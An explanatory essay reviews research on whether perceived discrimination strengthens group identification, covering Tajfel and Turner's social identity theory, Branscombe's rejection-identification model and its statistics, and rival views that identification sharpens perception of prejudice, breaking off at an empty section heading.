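# Does Discrimination Strengthen Group Identity? The Rejection-Identification Model, Its Rivals, and Language Models

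## What group identification and perceived discrimination mean

Group identification is how much a person sees a group, such as a nation, religion, profession or football club, as part of who they are. Perceived discrimination is the belief that oneself or one's group is treated unfairly because of group membership, whether or not that belief is correct. The two tend to be positively correlated. *Perceiving Pervasive Discrimination Among African Americans* (Branscombe, Schmitt and Harvey, 1999) lists studies of Jews, women, African Americans, Hispanics and lesbians in which people who saw more prejudice against their group also identified with it more strongly. Psychologists disagree about why. Most of the concepts they use in this debate come from social identity theory, which Henri Tajfel and John Turner developed at the University of Bristol in the 1970s.

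### Social identity theory and the minimal group

Realistic group conflict theory, an older account, traced hostility between groups to competition over scarce things such as wealth, power or the prize in a contest. It implied that the groups with the least should resent the groups with the most. Tajfel and Turner (1979), in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*, pointed out that for decades researchers had often found that members of subordinate groups instead belittled their own group and thought well of the dominant one. Then, within about ten years, studies of Black Americans, French Canadians and Maoris began to show a new pride and militancy, although the material position of such groups had often improved, so deprivation alone could not explain the change.

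Tajfel and Turner's explanation starts from social identity, the parts of a person's self-image that come from the social categories they see themselves as belonging to. People want to think well of themselves, and some of their self-regard depends on their groups. A group looks good or bad only by comparison with other groups, so people want their in-group (the group they belong to in a given situation) to compare well with the out-group (the group they contrast it with). If it compares badly, they have a reason to leave it or to raise its standing.

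The theory grew out of an experiment by Tajfel, Billig and colleagues (1971), reported in *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour*. The researchers wanted to see how people behave when their group has no history of hostility and they have nothing to gain for themselves. They showed schoolboys of 14 and 15 a series of paintings by Paul Klee and Wassily Kandinsky and asked which they preferred. Each boy then learned privately which group he was in, supposedly because of his taste in art. The experimenters had actually assigned the groups at random (Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, *Minimal Group Effect*). No boy knew who else was in his group. Psychologists call a group with an arbitrary label and no history or shared interest a minimal group.

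Each boy then worked alone through a booklet of payoff tables, choosing how to divide money between two other boys whom he knew only by code number and group. He could never pay himself. When both recipients came from the same group, the boys split the money more or less evenly. When one came from each group, they favored their own. In an example from the open textbook publisher Lumen Learning, a boy might award 8 points to the member of his own group and 3 to the other, although the same table offered 13 points each. His group would get five fewer points but finish five ahead of the other group. Tajfel and Turner reported that across these experiments the size of the lead mattered more to the boys than their group's total winnings, though fairness also influenced their choices.

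One obvious objection is that the boys acted as group members because the experimenter, by talking about groups and handing out a booklet about them, seemed to be asking for it. Tajfel and Turner answered that in interviews afterward only a tiny minority of participants had any idea of the hypothesis, and that even these did not always act on it. They added that even if a hint was enough, this would not explain why it produced rivalry so much more easily than cooperation or an even split. Their reply is fair, but the boys may still have been applying a rule they had learned about how teams behave, without being motivated by self-regard. A 2017 review by Pechar and Kranton, which Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues summarize, fits that reading to some extent. It found that reminders of loyalty or competition increased favoritism in minimal groups, and reminders of equality reduced it.

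The finding of in-group favoritism has held up well. Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues also describe a 2025 study by Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup that found it in all 20 countries examined, at varying strength. The evidence is weaker for the motive that Tajfel and Turner proposed. Rivera, Vu and Backstrom (2024), in *Self-esteem, ingroup favoritism, and outgroup evaluations*, pooled 37 studies and found that people with high self-esteem liked their own group more but also liked out-groups somewhat more. Attachment to one's own group is therefore a poor predictor of hostility toward other groups.

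Turner's later work, self-categorization theory, deals with which identity is active at a given moment. People can define themselves at varying levels of abstraction (Steffens et al., 2014). A woman from Naples may think of herself as an individual among old friends, as a Neapolitan when a colleague from Milan jokes about the south, and as a European when the conversation turns to the United States. The level depends on whom people are comparing themselves with, so an out-group in one situation can be part of the in-group in another. A textbook guide from the publisher Zanichelli (2016) lists the usual triggers for a group identity: direct reminders of membership, the presence of out-group members, being in a minority, and rivalry.

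Standing out from the people nearby does not necessarily have a lasting effect on group identification. In *Effects of identifiability in the long run*, Branscombe and Postmes asked 126 African American women at the University of Kansas whether "being American" or "being Black" mattered more to who they were. Growing up among mostly white neighbors had no direct effect on their answers. Branscombe and Postmes suggest that people may soon get used to standing out.

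### How psychologists measure identification

Researchers measure the more lasting attachment with questionnaires that ask how far respondents agree with a set of statements, usually on a scale from 1 to 7 or 1 to 10. La Barbera and Capone (2016), in *Five Dimensions of European Identity*, used "I feel a bond with Europeans" and "I am glad to be European". An older questionnaire, the Collective Self-Esteem Scale, includes "In general, belonging to social groups is an important part of my self-image". The first statement is about ties to other members, the second is about pride, and the third is about importance to self-image. Many studies average such answers into a single score and call it identification.

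Several researchers have objected to measuring identification with a single score. In *A Three-Factor Model of Social Identity*, Cameron analyzed 1,078 people's answers about their university, gender or nationality, and found that a model with three parts (importance, feelings about the group, and ties to its members) fitted the data better than a model with one or two. Leach and colleagues proposed five parts in *Group-level self-definition and self-investment* (2008). They kept importance, satisfaction and solidarity, and added the sense of being a typical member and the sense that members are alike.

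La Barbera and Capone tried the five-part version on 195 Italian students, and their figures suggest that the parts can be only loosely related. On the ten-point scale, the students averaged 6.09 for satisfaction with being European but only 4.20 for its importance to them. The two ratings had a correlation of .69, so they shared a little less than half their variation. Many of these students were content to be European without thinking about it much. Kachanoff, Taylor and colleagues (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Central of Group Identification*, reported a U-shaped relation between feeling and importance, meaning that a group can be central to people who feel very bad about it as well as to those who feel very good about it.

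A member of a stigmatized group, one that society devalues, may be proud of the group while knowing that others look down on it, and the Collective Self-Esteem Scale has separate questions for the two. Mistreatment may also change one part of identification while barely affecting another. In the experiments of *Group devaluation and group identification* (2010), evidence that society devalued a group raised members' satisfaction with the group more strongly and consistently than their solidarity with it or its importance to them. A researcher who had asked only about importance might therefore have concluded that devaluation had little effect.

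### What people perceive when they perceive discrimination

Questions about discrimination can also concern either personal discrimination, which is unfair treatment of the respondent, or group discrimination, which is unfair treatment of the group as a whole. A woman may be sure that employers underpay women but see no sign that her own employer underpays her. Branscombe and Postmes used personal items, such as "I feel like I am personally a victim of society because of my race". People have some reason to answer such items more cautiously than items about their group. Branscombe and colleagues cite research in which victims of cancer, rape and natural disaster played down how badly off they were, because seeing oneself as a victim is painful. The same person may therefore answer a question about "you" differently from one about "people like you".

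Perceiving a single incident of discrimination also differs from perceiving a pervasive pattern. A woman whose essay is harshly criticized can blame her writing, or she can make what psychologists call an attribution to prejudice, which explains a bad outcome by someone else's bias. In a 1991 experiment that Branscombe and colleagues describe, Crocker, Voelkl, Testa and Major had women write essays and gave them criticism from a fictitious male evaluator. After bad feedback, women who had reason to think he was sexist were in a better mood than women who had no such reason, although their self-esteem did not differ reliably. Blaming one reader's sexism can be fairly comforting, but a woman who believes that most readers are sexist and will still be next year can expect more rejection. Branscombe and colleagues expect that belief to do harm. Their questionnaire measured this belief, which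 experiments that stage a single insult do not test directly.

### Three responses to low status

Social identity theory also says what people may do when their group stands low. Tajfel and Turner named three responses.

In individual mobility, a person tries to move into a higher-status group, or at least loosens their ties to their current one, without changing the current group's status. Psychologists call it distancing when people reduce their ties or resemblance to their own devalued group.

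Social creativity changes how members compare their group with others without changing the group's actual position. Members can compare on a new dimension, as in an experiment by Lemaine in which children with poor materials for building a hut turned to adding things around it. They can treat a trait that was seen as negative as positive, as in Tajfel and Turner's example of the slogan "Black is beautiful". Or they can compare their group with one that is worse off instead of one with higher status.

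In social competition, a group directly challenges the existing order by trying to overtake the dominant group. Tajfel and Turner expected open conflict when groups compete over jobs, housing or power. Social competition includes protest and other collective action, meaning action to improve the position of a whole group.

Which of these responses people choose should depend on three beliefs. The first is permeability, or how easily individuals can leave their group for a better-placed one. Tajfel and Turner expected people to try leaving when it looks possible, and they noted that this can harm those who stay. As attachment to the group weakens, its members find it harder to see their common interests and to mobilize. The second is stability, or whether people can imagine the ranking turning out differently. Two football clubs that finish first and second agree on which did better, but they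 remain rivals because a new season is coming. Groups have much less to compete over in a caste order that everyone takes for a fact of nature.

Legitimacy is the extent to which the people affected see a status difference or unequal treatment as justified. It can change what a rejection means to them. In another experiment that Branscombe and colleagues describe, overweight women who had been turned down by an attractive man blamed their weight and felt worse than women of average weight did. Knowing the reason did not protect them, because they thought it was fair.

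The theory predicts that people are more likely to leave a low-status group when its boundaries are open. If the boundaries are closed and the status order seems settled, they are more likely to revalue the group or choose an easier group to compare it with. If the boundaries are closed and the status order seems both unjust and open to change, they should reject their inferior position fastest and challenge the group above them.

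Tajfel and Turner offered much of this as hypothesis, and later experiments support parts of it. Ellemers (1993), whose work Branscombe and colleagues cite, created groups in the laboratory and found that members of low-status groups identified more with their group when they could not move up on their own. Revaluing seems to be harder than the theory suggests, at least when people accept the ranking. Schmader, Major and colleagues (2001), in *Devaluing Domains in Response to Threatening Intergroup Comparisons*, told participants that another school or the other sex had outperformed their own group. When the status difference seemed legitimate, participants played down the importance of the skill if the group that outperformed theirs had lower status, but not if it had higher status.

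The theory is less clear about the order of events. Branscombe and colleagues read it as predicting that people who recognize discrimination will identify more with their group. But in Tajfel and Turner's chapter, members of a low-status group challenge the dominant group only if they still identify with their own. Identification may therefore result from low status, but it is also a condition for responding to low status in this way.

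Researchers have proposed several links between discrimination and group identification. Branscombe and colleagues' rejection-identification model holds that discrimination strengthens identification, because people whom the majority excludes turn to their own group, and belonging there makes up for part of the harm. A rival view holds that identification comes first, because people who already care about a group are quicker to see prejudice against it. Other researchers emphasize withdrawal, in which targets of discrimination distance themselves from their devalued group or turn away from the nation or majority that rejects them. The literature calls this second response disidentification. The common in-group identity model offers a remedy, holding that a shared identity that includes both the group that discriminates and the group that suffers it can reduce the division between them.

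## The case that discrimination strengthens group identity

Crocker and Major argued in 1989 that devalued groups rarely show lower self-esteem than dominant ones, although several theories predict that they should. According to these theories, prejudice lowers self-esteem because people tend to absorb others' opinions of them and because rejection reduces their sense of control. Branscombe and colleagues proposed one explanation, the rejection-identification model, in which lasting prejudice harms well-being directly but also improves it indirectly by strengthening people's identification with their group.

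### How the model works

Branscombe and colleagues expect that seeing prejudice against one's group as widespread and lasting lowers a person's well-being, makes them more hostile toward the dominant group, and strengthens their identification with their own group. They expect this stronger identification, in turn, to raise well-being. Take a Black woman who has come to believe that landlords, employers and police officers will often treat her worse because of her race. According to the model, she will feel worse and be angrier at white people, but she will also feel closer to other Black people, which will do her some good. Branscombe and colleagues allow that the overall effect on well-being could be negative, positive or close to zero, depending on the group and the situation.

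They expect the direct harm because they think people experience prejudice as rejection. Being left out is painful even when little depends on it. They cite research by Williams, Shore and Grahe in which people who got the "silent treatment" lost self-esteem and felt less in control. Rejection by a dominant group should hurt more, because that group holds much of society's power and prestige. Such rejection is also hard to avoid if prejudice is common in that group.

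People who face discrimination should identify more with their own group because they still need to belong somewhere. If the dominant group is unlikely to accept them, their own group is the best place left to look for acceptance. Branscombe and colleagues sum this up as "love the one you're with". This part of the argument depends on permeability, or how easily people can leave a group. Prejudice makes a low-status group harder to leave, and Ellemers's participants identified more with their low-status group when it was harder to leave.

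Branscombe and colleagues could also draw on some experimental evidence. Simon and colleagues had found in 1998 that gay men identified more with the gay movement after being reminded of their group's low standing. In the same year, Abelson and colleagues reported that people who faced discrimination from a single person responded as individuals, while those who faced it from several members of an out-group responded more as members of their own group. An experiment with people who had body piercings also suggested that discrimination strengthens group identity.

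Identification might then improve well-being for several reasons. *To be or not to be (a prisoner)*, a recent article on prisoners' identification with one another, summarizes research on what psychologists call the social cure. Groups that matter to people give them security, meaning and a sense of agency, and members support each other. A devalued group may offer some of this just by bringing its members together. Frable, Platt and Hoey, whom Branscombe and colleagues cite, found that gay, lesbian, bisexual and bulimic people had higher self-esteem and were less anxious and depressed when they were around others like themselves.

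In the model, hostility comes mainly from a sense of injustice. People who think they deserve equal treatment but are repeatedly denied it would be expected to resent the group responsible. Branscombe and colleagues therefore limited their main claims to prejudice that its targets see as illegitimate. They chose to study African Americans partly because earlier research had found that African Americans generally see racial discrimination this way.

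### The 1999 study

Branscombe and colleagues gave questionnaires to 139 African American volunteers with an average age of 22. About half were taking an introductory psychology course, and the researchers recruited the others through the Black Student Union, local churches and other mainly African American organizations. Members of such organizations probably identify with their group more than most. The average identification score was high, at 3.32 on a scale from 1 to 4, which left little room for discrimination to raise it.

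The researchers measured how pervasive people thought prejudice was using ten scenarios based on interviews with African Americans about their own experiences. In one, a waiter in an expensive restaurant serves everyone else first. In others, an apartment manager says the apartment is already taken, or an officer writes a parking ticket even though the driver has just returned to the car. Participants imagined each event happening to them and rated how much racial prejudice would explain it, from 0 to 100 percent.

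The average answer was 62 percent. Participants were most suspicious of an estate agent who took them only to homes in exclusively Black areas (82 percent), and least suspicious of a boss who told them they were doing their job less well than others (47 percent). Individual averages ranged from 11 to 97.5 percent. In a separate test, 34 members of the Black Student Union rated such treatment as clearly illegitimate when prejudice was the cause.

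Two more statements measured past experience, namely whether participants felt that their race had made them victims of society and had cost them opportunities open to other people. The researchers combined these with the ten scenarios into a single underlying factor, which they took to represent a belief in stable, pervasive prejudice. They measured personal well-being by self-esteem and by how often people felt emotions such as sadness and helplessness. They measured what they called collective well-being by asking whether people were glad to belong to their social groups and felt they were worthy members.

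They analyzed the answers of 130 participants with structural equation modeling. Researchers using this method draw a diagram with arrows showing which factors they think influence which others. A program then estimates the strength of each arrow, or path, and checks how closely the diagram reproduces the correlations in the data. The diagram fit the data well. The chi-square statistic, which is zero for an exact match, was 17.67 with 14 degrees of freedom, so the mismatch was not significant. Two other measures of fit were .969 and .985, and researchers usually accept anything above .90. Every path was statistically significant and ran in the predicted direction.

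The total effect of perceived prejudice, which is its direct harm minus the benefit that came through identification, was -.26 for personal well-being and -.16 for collective well-being, so identification reduced the harm but did not remove it. These effects are standardized, so a participant who scored one standard deviation higher on perceived prejudice would typically score about a quarter of a standard deviation lower on personal well-being. The model explained 9 percent of the variation in personal well-being and 19 percent of the variation in collective well-being.

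The individual correlations fit the model less neatly. Identification had a correlation of .26 with feeling that racism had already harmed one personally, but only .09 with expecting prejudice in the ten scenarios, which included restaurants and job interviews. The second correlation is too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size. Yet the scenarios were the researchers' main measure of whether people expect repeated prejudice, and according to the theory, this expectation leads people to turn to their own group.

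When Branscombe and colleagues added a path from identification back to perceived prejudice, its weight was only .06 and not significant. They also used the same data to test a model in which unhappy people are quicker to see prejudice. It fitted well too, but they rejected it because its paths were not significant. This is a weak reason, because the path from personal well-being to perceived prejudice was -.24, nearly as strong as the total effect of -.26 they reported in the other direction. With 130 people, an effect of this size can easily be significant in one sample and not in another.

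The estimate of harm also depended on which other variables were in the analysis. When the researchers left out identification and hostility, the effect of perceived prejudice on personal well-being shrank from -.26 to -.15 and was no longer significant. The rejection-identification model predicts that identification masks some of the harm, which could explain part of the change. But total effects already include the benefit from identification, so leaving it out should not by itself have made the total smaller. A more likely reason is that the underlying factor of perceived prejudice was based on only two measures, and its meaning shifted somewhat with the other variables in the analysis.

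### How two real effects can hide each other

One of the model's most useful ideas is statistical. If discrimination hurts people directly but also helps them a little through their group, the two effects partly cancel, and a researcher who looks only at the overall correlation may conclude that discrimination does nothing. The relation is simple:

total effect = direct effect + (effect of discrimination on identification × effect of identification on well-being)

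In the correlations that Branscombe and colleagues published, a moderate harm and a moderate benefit of discrimination nearly cancel out. Past experience of discrimination had a correlation of only -.07 with how glad people were to belong to their groups. But people with more such experience identified more strongly with their groups (.26), and people who identified more strongly were much gladder to belong (.47). A standard regression formula separates the direct link between discrimination and gladness from the indirect link through identification. Among people with equal identification, one more standard deviation of past discrimination goes with about .21 standard deviations less gladness. Among people with equal past discrimination, one more standard deviation of identification goes with about .52 standard deviations more. The indirect link is therefore .26 × .52, or about .14, and the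 total is -.21 + .14 = -.07.

This example makes the model look better than it should, because feeling glad to belong to one's groups is close to what psychologists mean by identification. The researchers left out one part of the Collective Self-Esteem Scale because it overlapped too much with identification, but the part they kept overlaps as well. Self-esteem is a fairer test, and the same calculation splits its correlation of -.09 with past discrimination into a direct effect of about -.15 and a benefit through identification of about .06. Identification would then make up for roughly two fifths of the harm to self-esteem.

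The sum comes out right whatever causes what, because it only divides up a correlation. If people who identify strongly are quicker to notice discrimination, the same three correlations produce the same numbers, but it would be wrong to describe the .06 as a benefit of discrimination. Likewise, a researcher who finds no correlation between discrimination and well-being cannot assume that a hidden benefit is cancelling out a hidden harm, since there may be neither.

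### Women, men and foreign students

If the model is right, discrimination should affect people differently depending on their group's status in society. A man who loses a job to a woman because of his sex has suffered discrimination, but he has little reason to think that society looks down on men. Schmitt, Branscombe and colleagues tested this with 220 female and 203 male psychology students in *Perceiving Discrimination Against One's Gender Group has Different Implications for Well-Being*. They cite earlier research in which women tended to name unequal pay and fear of sexual assault as examples of discrimination, while men tended to name having to pay on dates and being more likely to get a speeding ticket.

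The women in the study reported much more discrimination than the men, averaging 6.16 on an eight-point scale of the disadvantages their sex faced, compared with 3.85 for the men. The model fitted the women's data well. Women who perceived more discrimination had lower well-being, which now included depression, anxiety and life satisfaction, and identified more with women. Among the men, perceived discrimination predicted neither well-being nor identification with men.

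The effects among women were small. The path from discrimination to well-being was -.18, the link between discrimination and identification was .17, and the path from identification to well-being was .20. Identification therefore offset .17 × .20, or about .03, which is about a fifth of the harm. The resulting total, -.18 + .03, matches the -.15 that Schmitt and colleagues reported. To offset all of the harm, the link between discrimination and identification would have needed to be .90.

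Schmitt and colleagues gave these weights for a version of the model in which identification leads to perceived discrimination. In a model with three connected factors, reversing that path changes neither the weights nor the fit, and both versions scored .93 and .94 on the two fit measures. So the study could not show which came first. The researchers replied that if identification made people see discrimination, it should do so among men as well as women. That is reasonable, but identification could work differently in groups of different status. A woman who thinks a great deal about her sex will find more examples of sexism against it than a man who thinks as much about his.

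Another difficulty is that the researchers combined four measures of perceived discrimination into one factor, as in the 1999 study, although two of them correlated differently with pride and self-esteem. Women who thought that men enjoyed privileges were prouder of being women (.23), but women who had experienced more sexism themselves were hardly any prouder (.09). Personal experience of sexism went with lower self-esteem (-.14), while belief in male privilege had almost no relation to it (-.03). The harm and the stronger identification may therefore come from two different beliefs. If so, a woman who has suffered little sexism can still feel solidarity with other women because she thinks men have it easier, and suffering a good deal of sexism need not bring her closer to them.

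These correlations also differed less between the sexes. Men who thought that women enjoyed privileges tended to like being men more (a correlation of .22), and the corresponding correlation for women was .17. Schmitt and colleagues showed that the model worked differently for women and men, but their test compared all of the model's estimates at once, including how well each questionnaire measured what it was supposed to.

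Schmitt, Spears and Branscombe (2002), in *Constructing a minority group identity out of shared rejection*, tested the model on international students at a university. These students could identify with at least two groups, their compatriots and international students in general. Those who perceived more prejudice from the host university identified more with other international students, but not more with their home country. This stronger identification with other international students partly offset the harm to their self-esteem.

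This result makes the model more precise. The students who felt excluded identified more with international students as a group, a category that may have meant little to them before they left home and that the host university had in effect created by treating them all as outsiders. If rejection simply strengthened people's existing group identities, a student from Brazil should have felt more Brazilian instead. The result also makes it less likely that a strong group identity came first and made students quick to see prejudice, since they are unlikely to have arrived with a strong attachment to "international students". Such an attachment could, however, have grown after they arrived for other reasons, such as sharing a residence.

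Researchers have since tested the model on many other groups. *Perceived discrimination, group identification, and life satisfaction among multiracial people* tests it on people whose category has often been missing from forms and official records. *Consequences of Perceived Personal and Group Discrimination*, an article on people with hearing and visual impairments, cites support for the model among women, older adults, and Black and Latino Americans, but also cites studies that supported it only in part or not at all. It describes one study of people with disabilities in which those who saw more stigma against their group identified with it more and took more pride in being disabled. Those with more pride also had higher self-esteem.

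### How much harm discrimination does

The best supported part of the model is its claim that perceived discrimination directly harms well-being. *The consequences of perceived discrimination for psychological well-being* (2014), a meta-analysis led by Schmitt, combined 328 correlations from studies with 144,246 participants. The average correlation between perceived discrimination and well-being was -.23. As the model predicts, it was stronger for disadvantaged groups (-.24) than for advantaged ones (-.10). But the correlation for advantaged groups was still negative, so discrimination may not be as harmless to privileged people as it seemed to be among the male students. Personal discrimination was also more strongly linked to well-being than group discrimination was, which matches the pattern among the women.

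A correlation could arise because unhappy people see more prejudice. In the meta-analysis, the correlation fell to -.15 but remained significant in studies that followed people over time and controlled for their earlier well-being. The meta-analysis also included experiments, with 2,640 participants in total. Leading people to think that discrimination against their group was common lowered their well-being by a quarter of a standard deviation. But people who were led to blame one bad event on discrimination felt no worse than people who blamed the same kind of event on themselves. In 1999, Branscombe and colleagues had drawn the same distinction between pervasive prejudice and a single incident.

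*The Immediate Effect of Discrimination on Mental Health* (Emmer, Dorn and Mata, 2024) updated the experimental evidence with 73 randomized studies and 12,097 participants. Discrimination worsened mental health by .30 of a standard deviation on average. The effect was about twice as large in experiments that suggested discrimination was pervasive (.55) as in those that staged a single event (.25). Unlike the 2014 review, this one found that single events did some harm. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because the earlier figure came from comparing blaming prejudice with blaming oneself, which is also unpleasant, while Emmer and colleagues included a wider range of experiments.

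Emmer and colleagues found the largest effects, .66 of a standard deviation, on outcomes such as anger and hostility. This roughly fits the model's hostility path, although feeling angry after an insult in a laboratory is very different from lasting hostility toward white people. Emmer and colleagues warn that most participants were young, educated women and that ethics limits what researchers can do to people in an experiment. They think real discrimination probably does more harm than their averages suggest.

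### Whether identification protects people

According to the model, discrimination raises group identification, and identification protects people's well-being. Either claim can be true without the other. The male students identified no more strongly with men when they saw discrimination against men, but those who did identify strongly had higher well-being, so identification was good for them even though discrimination had not raised it. It is also possible that people turn to their group after a rejection but feel no better for it.

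"Protects" can also mean two things. Suppose, with invented numbers, that frequent discrimination lowers the well-being of people who identify weakly with their group from 7 to 4 on a ten-point scale. If strong identifiers fall from 8 to 5, they are a point better off with or without frequent discrimination, but it hurts them just as much. If they fall only from 8 to 7, identification has made discrimination less harmful, which psychologists call buffering. The first pattern is enough for the rejection-identification model, provided that discrimination also strengthens identification, because the extra point then makes up for part of the loss.

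Many discussions of the model nevertheless describe identification as a buffer that makes prejudice hurt less. Branscombe and colleagues tested for this in the 1999 study that introduced the model, by checking whether the relation between perceived prejudice and well-being depended on how strongly people identified with their group. They found no evidence that it did on any of their four measures of well-being, though their sample was small for such a test and they could have missed a modest effect.

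The evidence for a general benefit is fairly consistent. *Basque Ethnic Identity and Collective Empowerment* summarizes meta-analyses showing that people with a stronger ethnic identity tend to have somewhat higher well-being. The typical correlation is .17, close to the .20 among the female students. But one of these meta-analyses found that identifying with a stigmatized group protected people from depression less than identifying with a non-stigmatized group. This weakens the case for applying social cure research to minorities, since much of that research is about groups such as work colleagues.

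The evidence for buffering is much more mixed. *Consequences of Perceived Personal and Group Discrimination* reports that a review by Schmitt and colleagues found varied results overall, with no significant difference between strong and weak identifiers in 46 percent of the samples that had tested for one. The results may vary because of something the studies did not measure, such as what group members say to each other about discrimination.

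Results can differ even between groups that surveys usually combine. *Asian Pacific Islander Desi American college students and COVID-19-related racial discrimination* examined students in the first year of the pandemic, when some people blamed Asians for the virus. Students who faced more discrimination were more depressed and anxious, and ethnic identity did not affect this link in the sample as a whole. When each group was analyzed separately, a strong ethnic identity weakened the link between discrimination and depression among East Asian, Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander students, but strengthened it among Filipino students. Splitting a sample into several groups makes chance findings more likely, so these differences need to be replicated.

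The kind of identification may matter as well. *Chinese Migrant Adolescents' Perceived Discrimination and Psychological Well-Being* studied adolescents who had moved with their parents from the countryside to cities. Discrimination did less damage to the collective well-being of those who felt good about their background. Positive feelings about a group are only one part of identification. Another is how important the group is to a person, and averaging the two into a single score could easily hide a protective effect that comes from only one of them.

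Strong identification could plausibly make discrimination more harmful. If being Filipino is central to how a student sees herself, an insult to Filipinos attacks something she cares about, while a classmate who rarely thinks about his background may be less bothered by an insult to his group. Emmer and colleagues cite research by Sellers and Shelton for this possibility, alongside the evidence that identification helps. In *When Identity Hurts*, Begeny and Huo (2017) extend the argument to people's standing within their own group. They argue that feeling valued by other members, which is usually good for people, can also harm the mental health of ethnic and sexual minorities.

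Based on their results, Branscombe and colleagues suggested that a multicultural society, which encourages people to value their own group, would protect minorities better than one that expects them to assimilate. They did not want to persuade people that prejudice is rarer than they think, partly because a group has to recognize discrimination before it can organize against it. They also pointed out that people have reasons to identify with a group that have nothing to do with prejudice, such as shared celebrations and friendship. If the benefit of identifying with a group comes mostly from these, encouraging people to value their group could help them whether or not discrimination had strengthened their identity.

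## The case that identity comes first, or that targets withdraw

The correlation between perceived discrimination and identification would also appear if identification increased perceived discrimination, because people who care about their group notice, expect and report more discrimination. Other psychologists doubt that rejection generally draws people toward their own group.

### Why strong identifiers see more discrimination

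In *Antecedents and Consequences of Attributions to Discrimination*, Major, Quinton and McCoy (2002) report that identification among Latino students correlated .43 with personal discrimination, .55 with group discrimination, and .51 with the tendency to blame prejudice for imagined setbacks. These correlations are much higher than those in the 1999 study of African Americans. They accept that discrimination may strengthen identification, but argue that identification also affects how people interpret ambiguous events.

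Many events are ambiguous because people seldom learn exactly why they didn't get a job or an apartment. A woman whose employer promotes someone else may compare herself with that person and see a difference in experience. If being a woman is central to how she sees herself, she is more likely to compare the women in the firm with the men. She may then notice that the last six promotions all went to men. Both comparisons can be accurate, but only the second points to discrimination.

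Major, Quinton and Schmader tested this idea on women who had earlier reported how much they identified with women. The women took a creativity test and learned that a male graduate student would grade it and choose a team leader. While they waited, a woman secretly working for the researchers either mentioned an appointment across campus, said that the grader "totally grades guys and girls differently", or said that he was prejudiced and never picked a woman. Every participant then got a low score and was not chosen as leader. In the third condition, the experimenter also let them hear that the only man in the group had been chosen.

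Few women blamed sex discrimination after the remark about the appointment, and many did after the remark that the grader was prejudiced. How strongly they identified with women made no difference in either case. After the ambiguous remark, strong identifiers blamed discrimination more than weak identifiers did, and as much as strong identifiers did when the prejudice was blatant. The women who heard the ambiguous remark all received the same result, so different treatment cannot explain their different answers.

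The researchers measured identification but did not assign it, so some other difference between the women could still be responsible. Quinton and Major came closer to a causal test. They had women rate how well six adjectives described either themselves or women in general, to make them think of themselves as individuals or as women. After bad feedback, those who had rated women in general considered sex discrimination a more likely cause than the others did (2.30 against 1.38 on a scale from 0 to 6), but the difference was not statistically significant.

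Operario and Fiske (2001) found a similar pattern in *Ethnic identity moderates perceptions of prejudice*. Ethnic minority participants met a white person working for the researchers, who acted in either an obviously or a subtly prejudiced way. Strong identifiers reacted more to the subtle prejudice, which weak identifiers tended to overlook. In a separate study, strong identifiers also said they were personally more vulnerable to discrimination. A survey of how much discrimination people have experienced therefore partly measures how much they identify with their group.

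Strong identifiers may be noticing real prejudice. The script in Operario and Fiske's experiment included subtle prejudice, so the weak identifiers were the ones who missed something. People can also experience mistreatment without labeling it. Major and colleagues describe a study by Magley and others of working women who had reported unwanted sexual behavior on the job that met the definition of harassment. Depending on the workplace, only 12 to 41 percent of them said they had been sexually harassed.

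### Blaming prejudice for a setback

Crocker and Major argued in 1989 that members of devalued groups can protect their self-esteem by blaming bad outcomes on prejudice, comparing themselves mainly with members of their own group, and caring less about things at which their group does badly. The first is called discounting, because a plausible outside cause lets people give less weight to their own failings. A rejected Black applicant who suspects that the interviewer is racist has less reason to conclude that he interviews badly.

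The early evidence was only suggestive. In the second experiment by Crocker, Voelkl, Testa and Major, Black students received an evaluation from a white student on the other side of a one-way mirror. The blinds were either up, so that the white student could see the Black student, or down. After a negative evaluation, self-esteem barely changed among students whose race was visible (+.06) and fell among those whose race was hidden (-.47). The difference was in the predicted direction but not significant.

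Later experiments produced clearer results when the prejudice was obvious. In the team leader experiment, women had higher self-esteem after blatant prejudice than after an ambiguous remark or none. Major and colleagues also describe an experiment by Spalding in which Asian American students received an unflattering, stereotyped evaluation from a white partner. Those who knew the partner was prejudiced against Asians scored 26.92 out of 35 for confidence in their performance, compared with 22.58 for those who thought the partner was liberal.

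Whether blaming prejudice helps depends on what people would otherwise blame. Schmitt and Branscombe asked women to imagine that a professor had refused to let them into a course. Women felt worse if he had refused because he was sexist than if he was a "real jerk" who turned everyone away. Major, Kaiser and McCoy repeated the experiment and added a professor who had let in everyone else and refused the participant because he thought she was stupid. Women were sadder and more discouraged in this version than in the other two, which did not differ on this measure. They were about as angry at the sexist professor as at the one who thought they were stupid. Blaming prejudice instead of themselves therefore seems to leave people less sad and discouraged, but about as angry.

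Group identity, rather than discounting, may be what protects them. Crandall, Tsang and colleagues (2000), in *Group identity-based self-protective strategies*, argued that encountering prejudice raises people's self-esteem by reminding them of a group they value. To separate the two explanations, they tested a stigma unrelated to any group. They had 81 male students eat either a mint or a clove of raw garlic before talking to an attractive woman, who then supposedly rated them as potential dates. The men who had eaten garlic blamed their breath and dismissed the ratings more readily, but the men who did this most had lower self-esteem.

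In another of their experiments, women prepared to talk by computer with a partner who had expressed either sexist or non-sexist views. Self-esteem rose among those who expected a sexist partner, although they had received no evaluation to discount. This fits the claim that group membership protects people, which resembles part of the rejection-identification model. The garlic experiment is weaker evidence for this claim, because the men who felt worst about their ratings had the most reason to look for an excuse. That would produce a negative correlation even if the excuse helped.

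Crocker and Major had also speculated that people who often see themselves as victims of discrimination might have higher self-esteem, because they would always have an explanation for setbacks. Major and colleagues concede that surveys generally show the opposite. Like Branscombe and colleagues, they now distinguish between blaming prejudice for one setback and believing that one faces it constantly. The remaining disagreement is largely about what the surveys measure. Someone who agrees that she has often lost opportunities because of her sex is reporting both lost opportunities and a reason for them. In Magley's study, unwanted sexual behavior was linked to poorer well-being, but whether women called it harassment made no difference.

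The team leader experiment also directly tested the rejection-identification model, because the researchers measured self-esteem and identification before and after. The remarks about prejudice did not significantly change how strongly the women identified with women. Those who blamed discrimination more came to identify somewhat more strongly (a coefficient of .26), as the model predicts. But women whose identification rose did not gain self-esteem, so the experiment showed no sign of the benefit the model predicts. However, the model is about pervasive prejudice, and one unfair grader may not be enough to make a woman seek comfort in her group.

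### When identification makes discrimination hurt more

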